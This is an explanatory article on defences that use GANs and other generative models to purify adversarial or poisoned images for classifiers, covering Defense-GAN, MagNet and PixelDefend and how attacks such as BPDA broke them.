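# Replacing adversarial data with GAN-generated data as a defence, and its risks

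## Tampered data, generative adversarial networks and what replacement means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its labels agree with those of a large set of examples. An attacker can tamper with these training examples or with the pictures the classifier receives once it is in use. One family of defences uses a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. The defender uses this model, often a generative adversarial network (GAN), to replace suspect images with generated ones or to decide which suspect images to discard. Most tests of these defences use small pictures, such as the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset or the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes.

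### Where the tampering happens

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attack happens at test time and does not change the model's weights. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linearity explains the weakness. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average magnitude *m*. An attacker who raises each value by *ε* where the weight is positive, and lowers it by *ε* where the weight is negative, increases the score by *εmn*. This shift grows with *n*, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the CIFAR-10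 images they altered this way.

A perturbation bound limits how much an attacker may change an input. The usual bound is on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Ordinary digital images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel at once by up to 8 levels. A pixel at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also used L0, the number of pixels changed, and L2, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. They conceded that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. A defence's score is hard to interpret without its bound and dataset, because bounds vary between datasets. Those on MNIST tend to be much looser, for instance 0.25 of the whole scale (about 64 levels), because nearly every pixel in a digit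 image is either ink or blank and people can still read the digit after such a change.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training pool, and training then carries the damage into the weights. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the most common way to poison labels is to flip them, which leaves the pictures unchanged but gives some of them the wrong label. In one experiment covered by the survey, well-chosen flips multiplied a classifier's error on MNIST by six. The attacker's share of the pool is usually under 30%, according to the survey, though far less can do harm. In another experiment it covers, a single inserted sample raised the error of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to between 15% and 20% on digits.

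A person looking through the pool may spot a frog labelled "truck", but not a clean-label poison, which has a correct label and looks normal because its pixels are only faintly perturbed. The term "backdoor" describes an attack's effect, which is that the model errs only when the input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attack can be both clean-label and a backdoor. Narcissus, one of three attacks that Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) set out to stop in *PureVQ-GAN*, plants a backdoor using correctly labelled images. The other two, Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, need no trigger. Gradient Matching shapes the poisons so that the training steps they cause resemble those that would teach the model a wrong label for one particular target image. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the model's feature space, the internal description of an image that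 the classifier uses to choose a label. Such attacks typically limit pixel changes to 8/255 or 16/255 and alter about 1% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is some 500 of 50,000 images.

An availability poison is a perturbation added to data so that models trained on it learn little. Data owners also use it as protection, for example on pictures they publish but do not want anyone to train on. Someone who removes the perturbation may therefore be an intruder rather than a defender, although the technique is the same in both cases.

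### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a pair of networks with opposed objectives. The generator *G* takes a latent code *z*, a short list of random numbers, and turns it into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes an image and returns its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. Training alternates between the two. One step changes *D* to improve these estimates, and the next changes *G* to make them worse. As a formula:

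$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rises when *D* gives real images a high probability, and the second rises when it gives generated images a low one. For a fixed generator with image distribution *p_g*, the best discriminator returns *p_data(x)* / (*p_data(x)* + *p_g(x)*). Substituting this into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *p_data* and *p_g*. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The game therefore has one optimum, where the generator's distribution equals the data distribution and the best discriminator returns ½ for every image.

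The original loss has a practical flaw. If the generated images and the real ones do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the same value however far apart they are, and the generator gets no hint about which way to move. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrated this with two parallel vertical lines a distance *θ* apart. The divergence between them stays at log 2 for every *θ* except zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to carry one distribution over to the other, is simply |*θ*| and shrinks smoothly as the lines approach. Their variant minimises that distance:

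$$\min_G \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

Here *D* is a "critic" that returns a score of any size, and 𝒟 is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions, so the score may not change faster than the image does. Arjovsky and his co-authors enforced this limit by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow interval, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) instead added a penalty to the loss that pulls the critic's slope towards 1 at points between real and generated images. They trained 200 randomly drawn network designs with the new loss and with the original GAN loss. At a middling threshold of image quality, 147 designs passed only with the new loss and none passed only with the original. Defense-GAN, the best-known scheme for rebuilding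 suspect images with a generator, uses this version because of its stability.

Even stable training leaves the generator short of the optimum. The proof of convergence assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator is optimal at every step, and that updates apply directly to the generator's distribution. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a finite network. The most common result is mode collapse, in which the generator produces little variety, or mode dropping, in which it leaves out whole kinds of image. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain that the original loss permits this because the discriminator only has to separate real from generated images. One boundary may be enough to do that, and the generator can then satisfy the loss by moving all its images just across it.

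Limiting the critic's slope does not remove mode collapse, and nothing guarantees that a neural critic finds the optimum, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Arjovsky and his co-authors thought that their critic, trained to its optimum, made collapse impossible. Measurements favour the textbook's view. On StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, Huang and colleagues list DCGAN, an early design from 2015, as recovering 99 kinds, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty 959, and StyleGAN2, a much later design, 940. Their own model, R3GAN, compares each generated image with a real one during training and recovers all 1,000.

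Even that is an easier test than real photographs. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN's recall, roughly the share of real images that fall inside the region its outputs cover, peaked at 0.57. StyleGAN-XL scored slightly better for overall image quality on the same dataset but had a recall of only 0.47, so good-looking samples are weak evidence of coverage. Recall can also miss a loss of variety. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes generators that reach every kind of image but lose the variety within each kind, because they map many different latent codes to nearly the same picture.

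### Four operations under one name

Papers use "replacing", "cleaning" and "purifying" for at least four procedures, which differ in what they do to the label and how much of the original image they keep.

In projection, the defender looks for the closest image in the generator range, the set of all images a given generator can produce. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does this by gradient descent on the latent code, minimising ‖*G(z)* − *x*‖² for each incoming image *x*, and passes the result to the classifier. At test time there is no label to preserve, because the classifier has not yet assigned one, and the nearest generated image may belong to another class. The projection keeps only what the generator can express from a short latent code, so if the generator has never produced a certain kind of coat, a picture of that coat comes back as something else. With a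 perfect GAN nothing would be lost, because the distance from a real image to its projection tends to zero as training converges. The recall figures above suggest how far GANs are from that.

An autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass, in which an encoder network compresses the image and a decoder network rebuilds it. MagNet, a 2017 defence that Samangouei and colleagues treat as the closest relative of theirs, works this way and uses no GAN. PureVQ-GAN passes a poisoned training set through a similar device, but adds a discriminator during training to keep the output sharp. Because the encoder works from the actual image, the output can stay close to it, but can also keep some of the tampering. Neither an autoencoder nor projection changes the labels in a training pool. That suits clean-label poisons, whose labels are right, but it doesn't fix flipped labels, such as a frog labelled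 "truck".

Drawing fresh samples replaces every original image, and it makes sense only for training data. The defender trains a generator that takes a class label as an extra input, then uses it to produce as many "frogs" and "trucks" as the new training set needs. Each new image's label is the one given to the generator, so it is correct only if the generator learned the classes correctly, which flipped labels in its own training data can prevent. The generated images may also lack variety. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated variety with the birthday paradox: if a batch of *s* images is likely to contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce only about *s²* distinct images. They looked for near-duplicates by eye in the output of a label-conditioned GAN, then among the best for CIFAR-10. Duplicates became more likely than not at a batch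 of 500 for aeroplanes, but a batch of 50 was enough for automobiles and frogs. That implies about 2,500 distinct images for each of those two classes, compared with 6,000 per class in CIFAR-10 itself. Newer generators do better, but the defender still has to check each class separately.

In rejection, the defender scores each sample with the discriminator, or with a model trained on generated data, and drops those that score badly. The remaining samples keep their labels and pixels unchanged, including any tampering the filter missed. Some of the dropped samples will have been clean. Branch and colleagues criticise EPIC, a filter for poisoned training sets, for shrinking the pool and risking the loss of good data along with the bad. At test time, rejection also leaves the user without an answer for the rejected picture.

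### What the defender assumes and what the attacker knows

All four procedures depend on the assumption that tampered data lies outside the distribution the generator has learned. Samangouei and colleagues expect clean images to lie near the generator's range and adversarial ones further away, and they hypothesize that replacement therefore removes the noise. This hypothesis is reasonable for a generator trained on clean images, without any adversarial noise. But a generator's range is wider than its distribution. The range contains every image that any latent code can produce, including codes that random sampling would almost never select, and an attacker can search for those codes.

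The assumption needs more support when the pool is poisoned, because the generator may have learned from the same pool. Some defenders train on a trusted set, a small collection of samples they take to be clean. Branch and colleagues instead train on the poisoned data and rely on the clean 99% to dominate what the model learns.

Adversarial training is easy to confuse with replacing adversarial data with GAN-generated data, partly because of its name. It adds adversarial examples to the training set, with their correct labels, so that the classifier learns to resist them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a version that replaces every training example with its perturbed counterpart, which is replacement in the opposite direction. Adversarial training needs no generative model and changes the classifier's own weights, whereas projection can be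 placed in front of a classifier without retraining it. Goodfellow and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial examples, reported that adversarial training cut one MNIST model's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The classifier remains vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training did not include.

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and, under the stricter definition that Samangouei and colleagues use, the details of the defence too. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can only submit images and see the classifier's answers. A common black-box method is to train a substitute classifier on those answers and alter images to fool it, since the same images often fool the target too. Ramirez and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the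 model but not the defence, while Samangouei and colleagues use it for one who knows both except for their parameters.

Two attacks are standard tests. The fast gradient sign method adds *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*) to the image in a single step, moving every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the classifier's loss *J*. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a longer optimisation to minimise the size of the perturbation plus a term that rewards misclassification, so it finds much smaller changes that still cause errors.

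An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. An attacker who has all of a model's weights but runs an off-the-shelf method that ignores the defence is not making an adaptive attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, illustrates the difference. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that found adversarial examples for every image they tried. They pointed out that testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that true robustness can be far lower when the attacks are weak.

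## Defense-GAN: rebuilding each image from a generator

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues published in 2018, applies projection to each image before classifying it. Other researchers later broke the defence, so its robustness figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Defense-GAN-Rec variant is more relevant today because it trains the classifier only on rebuilt training images, making it an early test of replacing a training set with generated data.

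### MagNet, the autoencoder forerunner

A year earlier, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) had started from the same assumption, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, the thin region that ordinary pictures occupy among all possible pixel grids. MagNet uses autoencoders in two roles. A detector rejects an image if an autoencoder's error in reproducing it exceeds a threshold. A reformer rebuilds the remaining images and passes them to the classifier. A large perturbation tends to produce a large error, which the detector catches, while a small one leaves the image close enough to the manifold for the reformer to move it back. Meng and Chen trained both parts on clean images only, and set the MNIST thresholds so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. They did not train the classifier on reformed images.

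MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, accuracy stayed above 99% against nine of the ten attacks tested on MNIST, counting rejected adversarial examples as correct.

An attacker who also knew the autoencoder's weights did far better, because they could treat the reformer and the classifier as one longer network. The Carlini-Wagner attack on this network, with the detectors removed, cut accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images to almost zero. Meng and Chen responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random at test time, which kept accuracy above 80% against an attacker who had targeted only one of them. They conceded that their good results might only reflect weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the suspicion that November, in *MagNet and "Efficient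 Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017).

### The search for the nearest generated image

Defense-GAN replaces MagNet's single pass with a search. The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN, without labels, on the clean pictures in the classifier's own training set, and keeps the generator *G*. Each incoming image *x* then goes through three steps:

1. Draw *R* random latent codes.
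2. From each code, take *L* steps of gradient descent on ‖*G(z)* − *x*‖², the summed squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and those of *x*. Only the code changes; the generator's weights stay fixed.
3. Keep the code *z\** that ends with the smallest difference, and pass *G(z\*)* to the classifier.

The search needs several starts because the error has many local minima. If it starts from a code for a 7, it can get stuck at the best available 7 even though the input is a 1. With *L* = 100, Defense-GAN-Rec correctly labelled 70.35% of clean MNIST digits from one start, 95.23% from five and 99.66% from twenty.

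More search steps produce a closer copy of the input, but if the input has been tampered with, the search also begins to copy the adversarial noise, because the defender has no clean version to aim at. Samangouei and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing. They used *R* = 10, a small convolutional classifier labelled model F, and a black-box fast gradient sign attack with *ε* = 0.3. "Rec" stands for the classifier trained on rebuilt images and "Orig" for the one trained on the originals. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

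| Steps *L* | MNIST, clean, Rec | MNIST, clean, Orig | MNIST, attacked, Rec | Fashion, clean, Rec | Fashion, clean, Orig | Fashion, attacked, Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.73 | 91.41 | 79.55 | 80.37 | 75.95 | 40.40 |
| 100 | 97.28 | 95.60 | 89.53 | 91.01 | 81.90 | 48.08 |
| 200 | 98.60 | 97.12 | 92.10 | 91.45 | 83.73 | 51.19 |
| 400 | 98.69 | 98.08 | 93.32 | 94.90 | 85.57 | 51.26 |
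| 800 | 99.34 | 99.38 | 93.19 | 95.88 | 88.32 | 55.20 |
| 1600 | 99.63 | 99.67 | 90.81 | 96.40 | 91.25 | 53.35 |

In the table, accuracy on clean images keeps rising as *L*, the number of steps, increases. On attacked MNIST digits, it peaks at 93.32% with 400 steps and falls to 90.81% with 1,600. Accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images also falls after 800 steps, but by less than the reported spread between runs. A defender who tuned *L* only on clean images would pick the largest value, which is too high for attacked digits. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that *L* and *R* are critical to the defence and may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack.

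The defender can also use the distance that remains after the search to detect attacks, by flagging any image for which ‖*G(z\*)* − *x*‖² exceeds a threshold. This worked well in the paper's tests when *L* and *R* were large, but small perturbations were hard to detect without also flagging many clean images, probably because they add so little to the distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 adds at most 784 × 0.09 ≈ 71 to the squared distance, whereas changing them by 0.1 adds at most about 8. A clean image that the generator reproduces poorly can easily have a squared distance of 8 from its projection.

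### What the search costs

At *L* = 200 and *R* = 10, the settings used for most of the published results, rebuilding one image took about 0.675 seconds on an NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card. The time doubles when *L* doubles. Restarts add much less time because they can run in parallel. Going from one start to twenty at *L* = 200 raised the time only from 0.543 to 0.825 seconds.

With 100 steps and twenty starts, the search took 0.414 seconds per image, and Defense-GAN-Rec reached 99.66% accuracy on clean MNIST digits and 94.56% on attacked ones. The default of 200 steps and ten starts took longer and was less accurate, at 98.60% and 92.10%.

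At 0.675 seconds per image, rebuilding a whole training set of 50,000 images takes about 9.4 hours, and every later test image also needs its own search. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, avoided the search by using a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution over latent codes and rebuilds it in a single pass. They reported that their defence ran about 50 times faster than Defense-GAN.

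Samangouei and colleagues thought their running times were acceptable for most applications. A year later, two of the three wrote with new co-authors in a follow-up, *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), that the search was "extremely slow in practice" and needed careful tuning for each dataset and generator.

### Training the classifier on rebuilt images

For Defense-GAN-Rec, the defender uses the search to rebuild the clean training images, keeps their labels, and trains the classifier on the results. Samangouei and colleagues expected this to make no difference in theory, because a well-trained GAN with enough capacity would reproduce clean images almost exactly.

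On MNIST the prediction roughly held. Without an attack, model F scored 98.60% when trained on rebuilt digits and 97.12% when trained on originals, at *L* = 200. At *L* = 1600 it scored 99.63% and 99.67%, respectively. The 1.48-point gap at *L* = 200 may not mean much, because Defense-GAN-Rec scored 97.28% in one experiment and 98.10% in another, both at *L* = 100 and *R* = 10.

The result was clearer on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images. On clean images at *L* = 200, the classifier trained on rebuilt images scored 91.45% and the one trained on originals scored 83.73%. The gap was still about five points at *L* = 1600. With a single start and 100 steps, which gives the worst reconstructions, the scores were 84.25% and 55.97% respectively.

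The gap probably arises because both classifiers receive rebuilt images at test time, but only one was trained on them. If the generator regularly turns a certain shirt into something more like a coat, only the classifier trained on reconstructions can learn to label that shape "shirt". If so, the gap measures how much the generator distorts clothing, and the theoretical argument fails on Fashion-MNIST because this GAN was not good enough to satisfy the argument's premise.

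The experiment provides only limited evidence for replacing training data in general. The test images were rebuilt too, so the scores do not show how a classifier trained on generated clothing would handle ordinary photographs of clothing. The training data was also clean, so there was no poison to remove. Oddly, Defense-GAN-Rec reached 96.40% on clean Fashion-MNIST, higher than the 93.46% of the best undefended classifier in the same paper, although a rebuilt image contains no more information about a garment than the original.

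The advantage of training on reconstructions also became unreliable under attack. Samangouei and colleagues paired four target classifiers with two substitute models that the attacker used to craft adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST, training on original images gave better accuracy in five of the eight pairings. On MNIST, each training method was better in four. Model F, tested separately on attacked Fashion-MNIST images, was more accurate when trained on reconstructions, with 51.19% against 45.94% at *L* = 200.

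Li and Ji found a steadier benefit with their autoencoder, which they trained to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. Retraining the classifier on the autoencoder's output raised average accuracy under three white-box attacks from 79.24% to 84.50% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 94.90% to 96.13% on MNIST. So the value of retraining seems to depend on which model rebuilds the images.

### Accuracy under attack

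For the black-box tests, Samangouei and colleagues let the attacker train a substitute on 150 real test images, plus synthetic ones labelled by the target classifier, and then use the fast gradient sign method with *ε* = 0.3, a shift of about 77 levels out of 255. They measured accuracy on the other 9,850 test images. On MNIST, the undefended classifiers scored between 21.28% and 80.50%, depending on the pairing of target and substitute, and Defense-GAN-Rec raised this to between 88.41% and 93.57%. Adversarial training at the same *ε* was better in half the pairings, reaching 98.43%, but fell to 11.20% in the worst one, so Defense-GAN's advantage on MNIST was its consistency across classifiers.

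Defense-GAN was much weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Defense-GAN-Rec scored between 37.20% and 58.60%, compared with 20.66% to 51.31% for no defence, and adversarial training did better in six of the eight pairings. The Defense-GAN paper notes that *ε* = 0.3 makes clothing hard for a person to recognise, and that the search settings were the same for both datasets. In a separate test with model F and 400 steps, accuracy was 88.44% at *ε* = 0.1 and 51.26% at *ε* = 0.3.

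The white-box results looked far better. Under the fast gradient sign method, the accuracy of a convolutional classifier called model A on MNIST fell from 99.7% to 21.7% without a defence, but only to 98.8% with Defense-GAN-Rec. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy with Defense-GAN-Rec was 98.9%. With MagNet, accuracy in the same two tests was 19.1% and 3.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MagNet, since the Defense-GAN paper describes only a reformer for it and no detector. Meng and Chen had also tested MagNet against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with *ε* no larger than 0.01, a thirtieth of the size used here.

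These white-box figures are too high, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. Model A with Defense-GAN-Rec scored 87.9% under the white-box fast gradient sign attack, but only 58.6% and 47.9% under the two black-box versions, with the same *ε* and search settings. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, so true white-box accuracy cannot be higher than black-box accuracy. The white-box attacks must have been too weak to measure it.

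The weakness probably comes from the search itself. A gradient-based attacker needs to know how a small change in *x* alters the classifier's output, and the search stands in between. Each step computes

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \, \nabla_z \lVert G(z_t) - x \rVert_2^2$$

where *η* is the step size. The final code depends on *x* through every one of the *L* steps, so the attacker has to apply the chain rule back through all of them. Samangouei and colleagues presented this as a strength, because the calculation becomes more and more prohibitive as *L* grows. But it only makes adversarial examples hard to find by one method. It gives no reason to think that they do not exist. Lin and colleagues later remarked that earlier projection defences, Defense-GAN among them, had either not faced attacks on the whole pipeline or had survived them because of this difficulty with gradients.

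The Defense-GAN paper reports that model A's accuracy under the white-box fast gradient sign attack was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200, and concludes that a longer search makes the defence more robust. But much of that difference could arise because the generator copies images poorly after a short search. For model F, cutting the search from 200 steps to 25 lowered accuracy by nearly six points even on clean digits.

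### Faces and colour photographs

The original tests also included CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The models classified each face as male or female. Model A scored 96.52% on clean faces. With Defense-GAN-Rec in place, it scored 92.55% under the fast gradient sign method and 82.10% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 74.65% for model B, another convolutional network, under the latter attack. The search used only two starts and the task has only two classes, so these figures are little evidence of how well the defence would work on harder photographs.

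Samangouei and colleagues warned that the defence depends on the expressive power of the GAN, and that GANs remain hard to train. They wrote that a badly trained or tuned GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Follow-up work on CIFAR-10 supports this warning. Lin and colleagues rebuilt clean test images with a simple GAN and 200 steps of direct search, and an existing classifier labelled only 44% of the rebuilt images correctly.

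The search's reconstructions had the smallest pixel error of all the methods that Lin and colleagues compared, 0.03 on average. Their own method, InvGAN, draws latent codes, generates an image from each, and trains an encoder to recover the code from the image. The defender can then start the search from the encoder's estimate instead of a random point, and needs far fewer steps. InvGAN's reconstructions had a larger pixel error, 0.08 after 200 steps, yet the classifier labelled 59% of them correctly. The reconstruction closest to the input in pixels is evidently not always the one that best preserves what the image shows. The classifier still mislabelled 41% of InvGAN's reconstructions, although nobody had tampered with the original images.

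## How Defense-GAN was broken

The published results for Defense-GAN showed not only an implausible gap between white-box and black-box accuracy but also suspiciously low error rates under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues set no limit on how far the attack could change an image, so it should nearly always have succeeded, if necessary by turning a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 1. Yet Defense-GAN-Rec misclassified only 1.1% to 8.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, depending on the classifier. Even on faces, the error rate was no higher than about 25%.

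Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attack had malfunctioned. They put its success rate at 30% on the most vulnerable model and under 5% on the strongest. The 30% is well above anything in the MNIST results, but far below the 100% that an unlimited attack should reach. They also list as a symptom a one-step attack that does as well as an iterative one, since many small steps should never do worse than one big one. Defense-GAN showed this symptom for three of the four MNIST classifiers, whose accuracy was at least as high under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack as under the single-step fast gradient sign method.

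### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues say a defence has "obfuscated gradients" when it makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven of them relied on this effect.

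The gradient can go wrong in several ways. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Others make random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Still others run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next round, so the gradient has to pass back through every round.

Defense-GAN belongs mainly to the third group. To attack it directly, Samangouei and colleagues "unrolled" the search for the latent code, treating its *L* steps as *L* layers of one very deep network. Differentiating the update rule for the code with respect to the input image *x* shows what happens to the gradient:

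$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta J_t^{\top}$$

Here *η* is the step size, *H_t* holds the second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to the code, and *J_t* describes how the generated pixels change with the code. The last term is the direct influence of *x* on the current step. Each step also multiplies the influence from all earlier steps by (*I* − *ηH_t*). Over 200 steps, a signal that grows by a tenth at each step becomes about 190 million times larger, while one that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size.

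An exploding gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to the image, so it doesn't predict the effect of a step of any practical size. A vanishing gradient loses the influence of the early steps, which largely determine whether the search settles on a 1 or a 7. Athalye and colleagues inferred from the published attack's failure that unrolling breaks the gradient, but they did not measure the gradients.

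The random starting codes were probably only a minor obstacle to the attacker, because accuracy hardly changed when Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker the exact codes.

A long search also makes the gradient slow to compute, but Athalye and colleagues do not count that as robustness. They write that if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find against one defence and one second against another, the first defence is no more robust.

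### A shortcut along the generator range

An attacker can avoid the search by looking for adversarial examples inside the generator's range. Suppose, for example, that an image has only two pixel values, *x₁* and *x₂*, and that the generator can produce only images with *x₂* = 0, so its range is the horizontal axis. Projection then means setting *x₂* to zero. The classifier changes its answer when the score *x₁* + 5*x₂* exceeds 0.5, but a person would keep the original label until *x₁* reached 0.8. The input is (0.4, 0), so its score is 0.4.

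Without the defence, the attacker needs a shift of only about 0.02. Moving to (0.4, 0.021) raises the score to 0.505, because the classifier is five times as sensitive to the second value as to the first. Projection undoes this attack by returning the point to (0.4, 0).

The attacker can instead move along the axis to (0.501, 0). The score is now 0.501, so the classifier gives the wrong answer, and projection doesn't move the point because it is already in the generator's range. This shift is about five times as large as the previous one, so the defence does force the attacker to make a larger change. But it cannot prevent errors between 0.5 and 0.8 on the axis, where the classifier is wrong about images that the generator can produce. A more exact projection would not help. The defender would have to change the classifier or use a generator that cannot produce those images.

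Athalye and colleagues carried out the same attack on MNIST, in what they call Evaluation A. They trained a Wasserstein GAN and a classifier with 99.3% accuracy, and for each test digit *x* searched for a latent code that minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to *x*, the second rewards misclassification, and *c* controls the balance between them. The search started from the code of the digit's own projection and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. The attacker needs to differentiate through the generator only once per step, so the gradient neither explodes nor vanishes.

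The attack succeeded on every digit. The mean distortion, measured as the L2 distance divided by the 784 pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for attacks on the same classifier without a defence. Athalye and colleagues give the increase as a factor of 1.46 (the rounded figures give 1.42). Before dividing by the number of pixels, the mean distance rose from 1.45 to about 2.1, and a distance of 2.1 is roughly equivalent to turning four or five pixels from fully black to fully white. A perfect projection would therefore have made attacks on this classifier less than 50% larger, whereas in the example they became five times larger.

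An attack that uses adversarial images inside the generator's range should also get past Defense-GAN's detector, which flags images that lie far from their projection onto that range. If the projection is perfect, the distance for these images is zero, which is smaller than for almost any real photograph or scanned digit.

However, Evaluation A does not defeat the defence that Samangouei and colleagues built, because their search is imperfect. Given an image that lies exactly in the generator's range, the search usually stops at a slightly different image nearby, which the classifier often labels correctly. In the two-dimensional example, a search that can miss by 0.02 might turn (0.501, 0) into (0.485, 0), back on the correct side of the boundary. Athalye and colleagues therefore attribute the 0% accuracy on MNIST to the principle behind Defense-GAN rather than to the implementation.

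### Replacing the gradient of the search

For Evaluation B, they attacked the real search with a technique of their own, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It applies to any classifier *f* that receives its input through a preprocessing step *g*. A purifier is supposed to return an image close to the one it received, so *g(x)* ≈ *x*. The attacker can then pretend, for the purpose of the gradient only, that *g* does nothing at all:

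$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In each round, the attacker runs the current image through the real defence, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels of the rebuilt image, and uses it to alter the current image. The next round starts from the altered image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many rounds they still tend to lead to an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker who skips the purifier when computing the output as well as the gradient does far worse, and fails completely against one of the defences.

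BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with a distortion of at most 0.0051 per pixel for the successful attacks. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" gives the attack's success rate as 45% in the main text, which matches the 55% accuracy, but as 50% in the appendix.

The two-dimensional example suggests why BPDA might struggle here. The true gradient of the defended classifier points along the *x₁* axis, because projection discards everything else. BPDA uses the gradient of the bare classifier, (1, 5), so most of each step goes in a direction that projection cancels. An attacker who followed this gradient would reach *x₁* = 0.5 only when *x₂* had also risen to 0.5, a distance of about 0.51, although moving 0.1 along the *x₁* axis is enough. A penalty on distortion, which the real attack included, can reduce this wasted movement but does not supply the right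 direction.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed six of the nine defences as broken, with accuracy near zero, and one, Defense-GAN, as partially broken in the slides for their conference talk. Carlini presented Defense-GAN to the audience as an open challenge.

### PixelDefend

One of the six was *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), a purifier built on the same assumption as Defense-GAN. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts the value of each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left. Unlike a GAN, a PixelCNN can assign a probability to any image. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples tend to have much lower probabilities than clean images, and proposed repairing an image by making it more probable.

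Finding the most probable image near the input is too hard to do exactly, so PixelDefend works greedily. It goes through the image row by row and visits each colour value once. At each position it picks the value within 16 levels of the original that is most probable under the PixelCNN, given what it has already repaired. An existing classifier then labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised a standard classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on fast gradient sign examples brought accuracy under attack to about 70%.

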